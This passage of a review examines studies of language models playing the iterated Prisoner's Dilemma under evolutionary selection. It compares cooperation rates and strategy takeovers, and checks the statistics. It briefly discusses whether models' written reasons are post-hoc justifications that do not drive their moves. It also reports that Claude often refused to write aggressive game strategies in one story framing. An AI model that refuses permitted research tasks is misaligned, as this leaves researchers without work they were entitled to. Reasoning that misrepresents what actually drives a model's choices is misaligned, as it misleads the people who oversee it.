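| 4 | 1.061 | 0.935 |
| 8 | 1.031 | 0.968 |

So a common strategy responds to smaller differences in score than a rare one does. The rounded numbers could also add up to more or less than 24. If there were too many players, the procedure removed copies of the lowest-scoring remaining strategy, one at a time. If there were too few, it added copies of the highest-scoring strategy.

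With the advanced models and a 25 percent chance of ending, all twelve types kept exactly two copies through four updates. Payne and Alloui-Cros called this level of uncertainty an "equilibrium sweet spot", high enough to punish naive strategies but low enough to let cooperation persist. Rounding could also explain the unchanged counts, which show only that every type's relative fitness stayed between 0.866 and 1.118. Resizing cannot have hidden a change, because it takes copies from the lowest scorers and gives them to the highest. If the mean was 2.6 points a move, for example, one type could have averaged 2.3 and another 2.9 in every phase without either count changing.

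Those differences would have mattered without rounding. A strategy that scored 10 percent above the mean would have grown by 21 percent at each update, from 2 copies to about 4.3 after four updates, before any adjustment of the total. With rounding, 2 × 1.21 = 2.42 goes back to 2 at every update, so the advantage never accumulates. The run's outcome therefore depends partly on the update rule and does not establish that selection had reached an equilibrium.

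### Which players spread

The table gives the language models' cooperation rates and final numbers of copies. Each model began with two copies, except in the three-model contest, where each began with four.

| Tournament | Gemini: cooperation | Gemini: final copies | OpenAI: cooperation | OpenAI: final copies | Other types that did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 10% | 63.1% | 2 | 80.9% | 2 | Win-Stay Lose-Shift 6, Grim Trigger 5 |
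| Basic, 25% | 47.3% | 2 | 80.2% | 2 | Tit for Tat 3 |
| Advanced, 10% | 85.2% | 2 | 87.6% | 3 | Bayesian 7 |
| Advanced, 25% | 76.8% | 2 | 87.1% | 2 | No change |
| Advanced, 75% | 2.2% | 16 | 95.7% | 0 | Suspicious Tit for Tat 8 |
| Advanced, 10%, Random re-added | 84.4% | 3 | 87.3% | 2 | Bayesian 4, Generous Tit for Tat 4 |
| Three models, 10% | 92.5% | 6 | 95.7% | 3 | Bayesian 6, Claude 5 |

The models differed most clearly in the 75 percent tournament. Defecting scores higher in such short matches, even against Tit for Tat. Gemini cooperated in only 2.2 percent of its moves and spread through the population, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7 percent and had died out by the third phase. Suspicious Tit for Tat, which opens with a defection, made up the rest of the final population. Players of these two types almost always defect against each other, so by the end they scored little more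 than 1 point a round.

Payne and Alloui-Cros found it puzzling that GPT-4o mini cooperated more when matches were likely to be shorter. Match length accounts for much of this. When a match has a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, three moves in four are opening moves, compared with about one in ten when the chance is 10 percent. A model that opens with cooperation therefore gets few chances to retaliate in the shorter matches. GPT-4o mini still retaliated in five of the six or so cases in which an opponent had exploited it and the match went on, but it did not change its opening move.

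Resizing probably hastened its extinction. In the first update, Gemini and Suspicious Tit for Tat rose from two copies to four, Gradual and Prober disappeared, and the other eight types kept two. Rounding alone would have eliminated Gradual and Prober only if they had scored less than half the mean. That is unlikely because they open with cooperation, as most of the surviving types do. If Gradual and Prober had also kept two copies after rounding, the total would have been 28 instead of 24, and removing four copies from the bottom of the ranking would have eliminated exactly two types.

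The second update fits the same explanation. Gemini rose to eight copies and Suspicious Tit for Tat to seven, so two copies of each of the other eight types would have brought the total to 31 players. The procedure would then have removed seven copies, which matches the number that disappeared: two each of GPT-4o mini, Tit for Tat and Generous Tit for Tat, and one of Win-Stay Lose-Shift. Grim Trigger kept both of its copies, although it also opens with cooperation. GPT-4o mini would probably have declined anyway, but small differences in score may have decided which cooperators were removed first.

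Gemini averaged 2.21 points a move over the whole tournament, and GPT-4o mini averaged 2.17. These averages are so close partly because they cover different phases. GPT-4o mini played only while there were still many cooperators, and Gemini went on to play mostly against defectors.

In the other tournaments with twelve types, neither language model gained or lost more than one copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros nevertheless attribute GPT-4o mini's extra copy at 10 percent to its cooperativeness, although its average score was nearly the same as Gemini's (2.803 and 2.793 points a move). They attribute Gemini's gain in the mutation tournament to its adaptability and write that it finished with four copies, but their own population counts show three. They also write that OpenAI's basic model declined at 25 percent, but the counts show that Prober lost the copy.

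Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, and a second run might have produced different changes. The many matches within a tournament do not make up for this, because the outcome of one phase determines who plays in the next. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), by contrast, reports Prisoner's Dilemma experiments with 30 runs of each condition and paired statistical tests. The claim that language models are "highly competitive" also needs qualifying, because their average scores ranked between fourth and ninth in the six tournaments with twelve types.

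In the three-model contest, all three models cooperated in more than 92 percent of their moves, with Claude at 95.8 percent. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini cooperated more than usual because it realised its opponents were sophisticated, but it may simply have encountered fewer defections. After a round of mutual cooperation, Gemini cooperated again 99.2 percent of the time, the same rate as in the ordinary 10 percent tournament. Random fell from four copies to one after the first phase, and the remaining types rarely broke off mutual cooperation.

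In a single update of this contest, GPT-4o mini fell from five copies to three, Claude, Gemini and Bayesian each gained one, and the last Random player disappeared. If GPT-4o mini's count had stayed at five, the total would have been 22, and resizing would have removed two copies from the lowest scorer to return the total to 20. The mean counts every type once, so one low-scoring Random player can bring the mean below the scores of all the other types. GPT-4o mini may therefore have lost two copies despite scoring above the mean.

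### Styles of play

Payne and Alloui-Cros call a model's conditional response profile its strategic fingerprint. The table shows how often the advanced models and Claude cooperated after each outcome. It omits the 75 percent tournament, where most matches had no second round.

| Model and tournament | Both cooperated | It cooperated, other defected | It defected, other cooperated | Both defected |
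|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 10%, Random re-added | 99.3% | 23.4% | 45.1% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, three models | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10%, Random re-added | 99.1% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 6.5% |
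| Gemini 2.5 Flash, three models | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, three models | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

All three models almost always continued mutual cooperation, so they differed mainly in what they did after a defection. Gemini was close to Grim Trigger, which never cooperates again once a player has defected. Gemini returned to cooperation at most a fifth of the time after exploiting a cooperator, whereas Tit for Tat always does. GPT-4o mini was consistently more forgiving than Gemini, and Claude was the most forgiving of the three.

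These profiles depend on the opponents as well as the model. After being exploited, GPT-4o mini cooperated 15.5 percent of the time in the ordinary tournament with a 10 percent chance of ending, and 47.3 percent of the time in the three-model contest with the same chance of ending. That 32-point difference is larger than the 12-point gap between GPT-4o mini and Gemini in the ordinary tournament. The profiles use only the previous round, so they do not distinguish a first betrayal after long cooperation from another defection by Random.

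Other tests support a difference between these two models, but not a lasting one between their companies. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models against each other and against fixed strategies, without selection. In Prisoner's Dilemma matches that the players knew would last ten rounds, GPT-4o mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5 percent. Both rates are far below those in Payne and Alloui-Cros's longer tournaments, but GPT-4o mini again cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

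The order reversed in later models. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 percent. Anthropic's four larger models stayed between 69.0 and 71.5 percent, so some companies' models may change less than others. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, nevertheless found "striking parallels" between newer models and the styles that Payne and Alloui-Cros described. Affonso's figures allow a more direct comparison because they come from the same game, and they suggest that a style can disappear when a company releases a new model. Neither study put the newer models under selection. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) does, but its models write their strategies in advance.

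### Reasoning or recall

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they could play well by recalling known strategies. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory was of limited use because the models faced unfamiliar opponents and did not know when a match would end. They add that models with access to the same literature played differently. Neither point rules out recall. A model could apply a remembered rule such as Tit for Tat or Grim Trigger to a new match, since both can be used against any opponent for any number of rounds. Training could also have given the models different habits despite the shared literature.

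Gemini's shift to defection at 75 percent is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model was not following one fixed rule. Opening moves have no history, so the prompts for them in the 25 and 75 percent tournaments differed only in the stated chance of the match ending. At 25 percent, Gemini must have opened with cooperation in most matches, since it rarely cooperated after a defection and still reached an overall cooperation rate of 77 percent. At 75 percent, it almost always opened with defection, so the number in the prompt clearly affected its choice. But Gemini would have made the same moves whether it calculated that defection would pay or remembered that players should defect when they are unlikely to meet again.

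Unfamiliar payoffs can help show whether a model is calculating its moves or remembering them. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) argues that models' apparent competence in textbook games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma is fragile, and describes training models on newly generated payoff tables that they cannot have memorised. Changing only the description of a game is less reliable, because models often recognised familiar games from disguised rules in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026). But good play does not always depend on recognising the game. Under one disguise, a Gemini model recognised tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning traces and still played almost perfectly.

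Payne and Alloui-Cros used the standard payoffs, and the rationales they quote refer to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Tit for Tat by name. In one, Gemini's rationale for cooperating describes Tit for Tat as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving", terms from Axelrod's tournaments. Here the model recalled a lesson and applied it to a decision, so recall and reasoning may not be alternatives.

### What the written reasons can show

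Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models, a Gemini Flash model and Claude 3 Haiku, code a random sample of about 3,200 rationales. The models classified each rationale by whether it mentioned the time horizon explicitly, implicitly or not at all, and by whether it considered the opponent's likely strategy. They agreed on 84.0 percent of the horizon codes and 86.6 percent of the opponent codes.

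Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

On the question about the opponent, Gemini answered yes for 73.0 percent of the rationales and Claude for 85.5 percent. If they had answered independently at these rates, both would have answered yes 62.4 percent of the time and no 3.9 percent of the time, so they would have agreed by chance 66.3 percent of the time. Kappa is then (0.866 − 0.663)/(1 − 0.663), or about 0.60. For the horizon, kappa is 0.75. Payne and Alloui-Cros also report a single value of 0.79, which is higher than both.

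The coders disagreed mainly about what counts as considering an opponent's strategy. Gemini required an explicit hypothesis, such as that the opponent was playing Tit for Tat. Claude also counted any decision that depended on the opponent's moves. By Claude's standard, a model that cooperates because its opponent just cooperated is considering the opponent's strategy, although it may be doing no more than Tit for Tat does. The claim that models usually reasoned about their opponents therefore depends partly on which definition is used.

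The figures for the time horizon are uncertain too. A summary table says that 95 percent of Gemini's rationales and 76 percent of those from OpenAI's models mention it, but the combined counts from the individual tournaments give 70 and 58 percent. Payne and Alloui-Cros also say that OpenAI's model paid less attention to the horizon as matches became shorter. For the 75 percent tournament, their evidence is three mentions in ten rationales.

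Their main argument that the rationales matter is that the rationales correlate with the moves. At 25 percent, Gemini cooperated in 62.5 percent of the sampled moves when it mentioned the horizon and in 81.6 percent when it did not. In the mutation tournament the relationship was reversed. Gemini cooperated 93.4 percent of the time when it mentioned the horizon and 13.6 percent of the time in the 22 cases when it did not. When an opponent had just defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76.2 percent of the time if they considered the opponent's strategy and never if they did not.

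Correlations like these could arise because the reasoning led to the move, because the model favoured a move and then wrote reasons to fit it, or because the match history influenced both. A model whose opponent has just defected is likely to discuss the defection and also to retaliate, even if the discussion has no effect on its choice. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a model writing justifications afterwards would have no need to change them so predictably. But such justifications would also change with the move, because they have to fit it.

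Mistakes provide somewhat better evidence. In the sampled rationales from the 75 percent tournament, Gemini mentioned the horizon 146 times and cooperated in only one of those cases, when it had miscalculated the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.33. In another match, OpenAI's model wrote that both players had always cooperated, and then cooperated even though Random had just defected. Each unusual move is what one would expect from the written mistake. But these are only two examples, and a model already inclined to cooperate might have been more likely to make such mistakes.

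A direct test is to change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes with it. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) sets out this criterion. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives reason to expect that the answer sometimes won't change. It presents evidence that models can settle on an answer before writing their reasoning, and that researchers can shift the answer by altering the model's internal activity.

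*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) comes closer to a direct test for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies. After each sentence of its reasoning, they measured how likely the model was to name each possible opponent and to choose each move. They also deleted sentences one at a time and measured how each deletion changed the model's predictions for the text that followed.

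Some sentences in the model's reasoning, such as those summarising the opponent's past moves, affected the reasoning that followed. The model's belief about its opponent tended to change before its choice of move did. The belief typically settled 29 percent of the way through the reasoning against Always Defect and 88 percent of the way through against Tit for Tat. The choice of move settled at about 98 percent. After several mutual defections, the model often mistook Tit for Tat for Always Defect and kept defecting. In 94.6 percent of the rounds that ended with a wrong belief about Tit for Tat, the model had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning.

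These results make it more plausible that written reasoning can influence a move. But a belief that changes before a move doesn't necessarily cause it, and deleting a sentence mainly tested how it affected later text. The model had also been trained to reason at length, whereas the models in the evolutionary tournaments gave short explanations. It is still unclear how much those explanations affected the moves.

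### Two tournaments without selection

Two other tournaments had language models choose every move, but neither let successful players multiply. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025), models from undisclosed developers played against a large collection of classical strategies. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) studied rival teams of agents.

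| | Payne and Alloui-Cros | Singh and colleagues | Tonini and Galke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Five from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Not named | Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 Reasoning and Cogito 14B |
| **Opponents** | Up to ten programs and other models | 240 classical strategies and other models | Copies of the same model |
| **Match length** | 10, 25 or 75% chance of ending; at most 30 rounds | 50 rounds, or a 5% chance of ending | Players could leave after any round, up to a limit |
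| **Repetitions** | One per condition | 20 per pair of players | Five per condition |
| **Scores** | Points per move and final copies | An average advantage of "12.6 wins per round" | Not reported |
| **Selection** | Yes | No | No |

Singh and colleagues conclude that language models perform at least as well as the best classical strategies, but they give no ranking or table of tournament scores that readers could use to check this. Wins are also a poor measure of success in this game, as Tit for Tat's record in Axelrod's tournaments shows. They describe the models as nice, quick to retaliate and generous, but their table of such traits covers thirteen classical strategies and no language models.

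The study also compared the best-performing model with ten people when an opponent changed strategy during a match. The results table shows the model adapting in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, but the introduction says that the models adapted more slowly. The payoffs are also hard to interpret. Against opponents with a fixed strategy, the model is reported to have cooperated in 81.4 percent of rounds and earned an average of 4.25 points a round. Under the study's payoffs, a player earns at most 3 points when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, so the model's average could not exceed 3 × 0.814 + 5 × 0.186, or about 3.37 points a round. Without an explanation of these figures, the study provides little evidence about how well language models play.

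Tonini and Galke give more usable results. They tested the theory that people cooperate more when repeated interaction is combined with competition between groups than when either occurs alone. Six copies of one model played in each tournament. The prompt called the moves "action a" and "action b". Every five rounds, the model wrote a plan, criticised it and revised it. In the first condition, each player played all the others and aimed for the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other, and players aimed for the highest team score. In the third, the teams remained, but players faced both teammates and rivals and pursued both goals.

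The table shows the share of cooperative moves, with the share for opening moves in brackets.

| Model | Individuals | Rival teams only | Teams, everyone plays everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi-4 | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, as the theory predicts, but Cogito cooperated most when it played only rivals. Tonini and Galke suggest that Cogito understood the game less well, since it correctly answered fewer questions about the rules and the state of play. They did not compare scores because players that left matches early had played different numbers of rounds.

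The combined condition changed the players' incentives as well as the social setting. Under the payoffs in the prompt, two teammates earn their group 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. A player pursuing the group score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does, so matches between teammates are no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. These made up 6 of the 15 matches in the combined condition, and Tonini and Galke found that they accounted for most of the extra cooperation. Players did not know an opponent's team on the opening move, but two of their five possible opponents were teammates, which gave them more reason to cooperate on that move. Keeping the teams but telling each player to maximise only its own score would show whether rivalry itself has an effect.

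## Simulations in which models write a strategy in advance

Willis and colleagues had models write complete strategies before play, whereas Payne and Alloui-Cros had to infer each model's strategy from its moves. A later study extended the Willis method to four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) then applied it to models from four Chinese laboratories. In all three studies, aggressive strategies seldom took over a balanced population when players made no mistakes. Random mistakes usually improved their chances.

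### How the simulations work

Willis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each model and prompt style, they collected 25 strategies for each of the three attitudes. ChatGPT-4o wrote the Python code for both models' strategies so that differences in coding skill would not distort the comparison. When a program had a bug, the researchers fixed it if the intended strategy was clear and otherwise had the model write a new one.

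The simulations used three styles of prompt. The default prompt explains the game and asks for a strategy with a given attitude. The self-critique prompt, called Refine, then asks the model to list the weaknesses of its strategy and rewrite it. The Prose prompt describes a situation with the same incentives as the game, such as a negotiation over trade rules, without using the language of game theory. The model writes a plan for that situation and then adapts it to the game.

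Disguising the game as a story made less difference than one might expect, because the models seemed to recognise its structure and still wrote strategies based on game theory. But the story could affect whether a model followed the instruction. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the story was about academic researchers who could share or hide their findings, so Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering.

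Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, so the opening move had almost no effect on the score. In the noise condition, each player made mistakes 10 percent of the time. The evolutionary simulations used a Moran process with 12 players and ended when only one attitude was left. Some populations started with four players of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players. Willis and colleagues ran each combination 100 times.

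If attitudes had no effect on scores, each would take over in proportion to its share of the starting population. Aggression would take over in 33 percent of runs from the balanced start and 67 percent from the mostly aggressive one. A takeover rate of 60 percent would therefore be well above chance from the balanced start but below chance from the mostly aggressive one.

### What each attitude earns

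The table gives the average points per round for ChatGPT-4o's strategies under the default prompt, without noise.

| | Against cooperative | Against neutral | Against aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 3.00 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| **Neutral** | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| **Aggressive** | 2.09 | 2.26 | 1.81 |

Aggressive strategies outscore their opponents but forgo the 3 points a round that cooperators earn from each other. Against an aggressive opponent, however, aggression earns more than the other attitudes, 1.81 points compared with 1.55. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, a short conference version of the study, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) warn that aggression could therefore sustain itself once it is common.

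The cooperative strategies were conditional. Against aggressive opponents they cooperated in 37 percent of rounds, while the aggressive strategies cooperated in 26 percent. Together with the payoffs, these rates imply that about half of the rounds in such matches ended in mutual defection and one in eight in mutual cooperation. The aggressive player exploited its opponent in about a quarter of the rounds and was exploited in about one in seven.

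The payoffs also help to check the cooperation rates. A player who exploits an opponent scores 5 points more than the opponent in that round, and the two score the same if both cooperate or both defect. The average gap in points must therefore be five times the gap in cooperation rates. Aggressive strategies outscored neutral ones by 0.71 points a round, which implies that they cooperated 14 percentage points less often. This matches the rates of 28 and 42 percent in Willis and colleagues' table, but they give the gap as 12 percent in the text. They also write that average payoffs must lie between 1 and 5, although a player that always cooperates with a defector earns 0.

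Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies gained almost nothing from their aggression. Under the default prompt, they earned 1.42 points a round against cooperative strategies, which earned 1.41. The aggressive strategies defected so often that their opponents mostly defected too. Unlike ChatGPT-4o's strategies, many of Claude's compared their running total with the opponent's when choosing a move, a kind of envy Axelrod had advised players against.

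### Which attitude takes over

The next table shows how often each attitude took over populations of ChatGPT-4o's strategies. Each cell gives the percentages for aggressive, cooperative and neutral, in that order.

| Prompt | Starting population | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Balanced | 14 / 53 / 33 | 16 / 42 / 42 |
| Default | Mostly aggressive | 66 / 19 / 17 | 59 / 20 / 21 |
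| Self-critique | Balanced | 19 / 48 / 33 | 28 / 38 / 34 |
| Self-critique | Mostly aggressive | 49 / 30 / 21 | 63 / 19 / 18 |
| Prose | Balanced | 13 / 38 / 49 | 23 / 41 / 36 |
| Prose | Mostly aggressive | 35 / 27 / 38 | 60 / 18 / 22 |

Aggression never took over more often than its starting share would predict. It came closest under the default prompt from the mostly aggressive start, at 66 percent without noise. In that population all three attitudes have nearly the same fitness, about 21.4 points summed over a player's eleven matches, so selection has no clear direction at first. (The three percentages in that cell add up to 102, so at least one of them is wrong.)

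Willis and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4o with self-critique carries a significant risk of ending in aggression, especially when the population starts with an aggressive majority. In their results without noise, however, the risk was higher with the default prompt (66 percent) than with self-critique (49 percent). With noise, it was higher with self-critique (63 percent compared with 59), but a 4-point difference is too small to mean much with 100 runs.

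Chance also plays a large part within each run. In the balanced population under the default prompt, a cooperative player starts with a fitness of 27.2 and an aggressive player with 22.8. This 19 percent lead only lowers the chance that the next player copied is aggressive from 33.3 percent to 29.6 percent. With 12 players, a short run of luck can overcome such a small disadvantage.

The formula for fixation probabilities, applied to the average payoffs with cooperative and neutral players treated as one type, gives aggression a 21 percent chance of taking over from the balanced start and a 61 percent chance from the mostly aggressive one. In the simulations, aggression took over in 14 and 66 percent of runs, respectively. With 100 runs, each simulated percentage has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so differences of this size can arise by chance.

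Cooperative and neutral strategies behave almost alike, so it makes sense to treat them as one type. Under the default prompt, they cooperated with each other in at least 99 percent of rounds, and most resembled Tit for Tat. Once the aggressive players have gone, chance mostly determines which of the two remains. The gap between the cooperative share (53 percent) and the neutral share (33 percent) is therefore weak evidence that a cooperative instruction helped, and the aggressive share is more informative.

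Claude's aggressive strategies were weaker under the default prompt and took over less often. Without noise, they won 4 percent of runs from the balanced start and 36 percent from the mostly aggressive start. Claude's neutral strategies won 40 percent of runs from the mostly aggressive start, although only two of the 12 players began as neutral.

### Newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

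The 2026 extension covered GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It kept the three prompts, the 1,000-round matches and the 12 players, but ran each combination of model, prompt and condition 500 times, reducing the standard error to about 2 points. Four models, three prompts and four conditions make 48 combinations, or 24,000 simulations. The study's conclusion gives the total as 4,800, which would be correct for 100 runs per combination.

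From balanced starts, aggressive strategies took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs without noise and in 14 to 40 percent with it, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Noise made these takeovers more common for every combination of model and prompt. From the mostly aggressive start, aggressive strategies took over in 12 to 65 percent of runs without noise and in 52 to 77 percent with it.

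The 77 percent highlighted in the abstract came from Gemini 2.5 Flash under the Prose prompt with noise. Two-thirds of the players in that population started out aggressive, so a process without selection would have produced 67 percent. The 10-point excess is too large to be due to chance over 500 runs, so selection did favour aggression there. But the only other combination to exceed 67 percent was Gemini 2.5 Flash with self-critique, at 73 percent.

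Two of the companies' models can be compared with their predecessors. Under the default prompt, without noise and from a balanced start, aggression took over in 4 percent of runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The drop from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4 Mini was larger, from 14 percent to 2 percent. The older and newer results are not fully comparable, because Willis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o code every strategy, whereas the extension had each company's model code its own. A written strategy can leave details open, such as how many defections count as a pattern, and different coders may fill them in differently.

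The extension concludes that a model's provider is the strongest correlate of the outcome, but its statistical tests support this only weakly. With the default prompt and a balanced, noiseless start, the aggressive takeover rate was 14 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 2 percent for each of the other three models. All three significant differences involve Gemini 3.1 Pro, including one between it and Google's other model, Flash. The discussion describes Flash as the more aggressive of the two Google models, but Pro was more aggressive under this prompt.

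An erratum shows that the finer results can easily change. In the first version, two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets contained only 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75 each. Adding the missing strategies raised the number of combinations in which cooperation was the most frequent winner from nine to ten out of twelve.

### Models from Chinese laboratories

In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar used one model, GPT-5.4 Mini, to code the strategies for all four Chinese laboratories, which makes the comparison between them fairer than the one between companies in the extension. ChatGPT-4o had coded Claude's strategies in the original study, although *Not a Monolith* describes the use of a single coder as new and states that the original, like the extension, let each company's model code its own strategies. The table shows the percentage of 500 runs in which aggression took over.

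| Model and prompt | Balanced | Balanced, noise | Mostly aggressive | Mostly aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Expected by chance* | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, default | 9 | 42 | 37 | 75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Prose | 13 | 40 | 48 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, self-critique | 16 | 38 | 44 | 74 |
| Qwen3-Max, default | 1 | 44 | 19 | 77 |
| Qwen3-Max, Prose | 14 | 31 | 36 | 67 |
| Qwen3-Max, self-critique | 12 | 29 | 43 | 58 |
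| Kimi K2.5, default | 2 | 28 | 17 | 59 |
| Kimi K2.5, Prose | 18 | 31 | 57 | 63 |
| Kimi K2.5, self-critique | 13 | 25 | 38 | 55 |
| GLM-5.1, default | 8 | 35 | 45 | 72 |
| GLM-5.1, Prose | 21 | 41 | 70 | 80 |
| GLM-5.1, self-critique | 23 | 35 | 55 | 66 |

Without noise, aggressive strategies took over balanced populations in 1 to 23 percent of runs, much as in the other two studies. With noise, they took over in 25 to 44 percent, and did better than chance in seven of the twelve rows. So the finding that aggressive strategies are at a disadvantage holds for these models only when players carry out their moves correctly.

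In the simplest case, Qwen3-Max's default strategies were two textbook ones, Always Defect and Tit for Tat, and the evolutionary result followed from arithmetic. Its aggressive strategies never cooperated. In a match of 1,000 rounds, Always Defect earns 5 points from Tit for Tat in the first round and 1 in each of the others, an average of 1.004, while Tit for Tat averages 0.999. Qwen's aggressive and cooperative strategies earned exactly these averages. The fixation formula gives Always Defect a 1 percent chance of taking over the population if it starts with four of the 12 players and a 20 percent chance if it starts with eight. The simulations produced 1 and 19 percent.

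Zúñiga Bolívar divides the laboratories into those that resist aggression, Qwen and Kimi, and those prone to it, GLM and DeepSeek. This division fits the results for the default prompt without noise, but not those for the Prose prompt, where DeepSeek's strategies gave way to aggression least often from the balanced start. It also fails for Qwen under noise, when its default strategies gave way more often than any other model's. Kimi's relative resistance under noise is more consistent.

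The study's broader claim that Chinese models do not form a bloc is better supported. Under the default prompt, from the balanced start without noise, the four Chinese models had an average aggressive takeover rate of 5 percent, as did the four models in the extension. Rates varied by 8 points within the first group and 12 points within the second. But each laboratory, like each company, contributed one or two models, so the figures do not show whether a result reflects the laboratory or the particular model.

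Zúñiga Bolívar also counted the combinations in which cooperation was the most frequent winner from balanced, noiseless starts, and reported six of twelve for the Chinese models and nine for the extension. The corrected count for the extension is ten, which widens the gap, but the difference is still not significant by the conventional standard (p is about 0.08). The count is also a poor measure because cooperative and neutral strategies are so similar. If they were interchangeable and aggression always came last, cooperation would win six of the twelve combinations on average by chance.

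To check whether the choice of coder mattered, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 recode eight of the 75 strategies in each set and repeated the balanced runs without noise. The most frequent winner changed between cooperative and neutral in five of the twelve combinations, leaving cooperation as the most frequent winner in nine. Aggression's share changed by no more than 4 points, and the study treats it as independent of the coder. That conclusion is too strong, because the planned test was whether the percentages stayed within 2.2 points, and they moved by 2.8 on average. Aggressive takeovers by DeepSeek V4 Pro's default strategies rose from 9 to 13 percent after only about a tenth of the strategies were recoded, and recoding all of them might have had a larger effect.

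### How self-critique changes aggressive strategies

Self-critique raised the payoffs of ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies against every kind of opponent, for example from 2.09 to 2.57 points a round against cooperative strategies. It also improved their results in a separate tournament against eleven well-known human-written programs. Willis and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous because it narrows the gap between aggression and cooperation and gives users more reason to choose aggression.

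The aggressive strategies scored higher after self-critique because they became less aggressive. Cooperative strategies gained even more, rising from 1.55 to 2.53 points against aggressive ones. The payoffs after self-critique are possible only if aggressive strategies cooperated in more than half of the rounds of these matches, compared with 26 percent before. A model asked to find faults in a plan for constant defection will probably notice that the plan provokes retaliation. Defecting less then improves the score, even though it departs from the instruction to be aggressive.

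The newer models follow the same pattern. In both follow-up studies, self-critique narrowed the gap between the average cooperation rates of cooperative and aggressive strategies, and it did so for all eight models. The gap shrank from 56 to 16 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67 to 34 for Qwen3-Max. Before self-critique, Qwen's aggressive strategies always defected against cooperative ones and earned 1.004 points. Afterward, they earned 2.42.

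The studies summarise the gap in payoffs with an index of differential capabilities:

index = (average aggressive payoff)/(average cooperative payoff),

where each average gives equal weight to aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents. A value of 1 means that the two attitudes earn the same. Self-critique raised the index for all eight newer models, to as much as 0.925 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For ChatGPT-4o it rises from 0.82 to 0.87, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.60 to 0.80.

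A higher index can result from worse cooperative strategies as well as better aggressive ones. GLM-5.1's index rose from 0.704 to 0.848, but it would have reached only 0.766 if its cooperative strategies had kept their earlier payoffs, so their decline accounts for more than half of the rise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's neutral strategies fell from 2.98 points against each other to 2.50 with self-critique, although Willis and colleagues write that self-critique had no significant effect on cooperative and neutral strategies. Their statement is true of ChatGPT-4o.

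The effect of self-critique on takeovers depends on the starting population and on noise. From balanced starts without noise, self-critique raised aggression's share for both of the original models and all four Chinese ones, most clearly for GLM-5.1, where it rose from 8 to 23 percent. From the mostly aggressive start, self-critique lowered aggression's share for ChatGPT-4o from 66 to 49 percent. Before self-critique, aggression was the best reply to aggression. Afterwards, against an aggressive strategy, another aggressive strategy earned 2.20 points and a cooperative one earned 2.53, so cooperative players could spread even as a minority.

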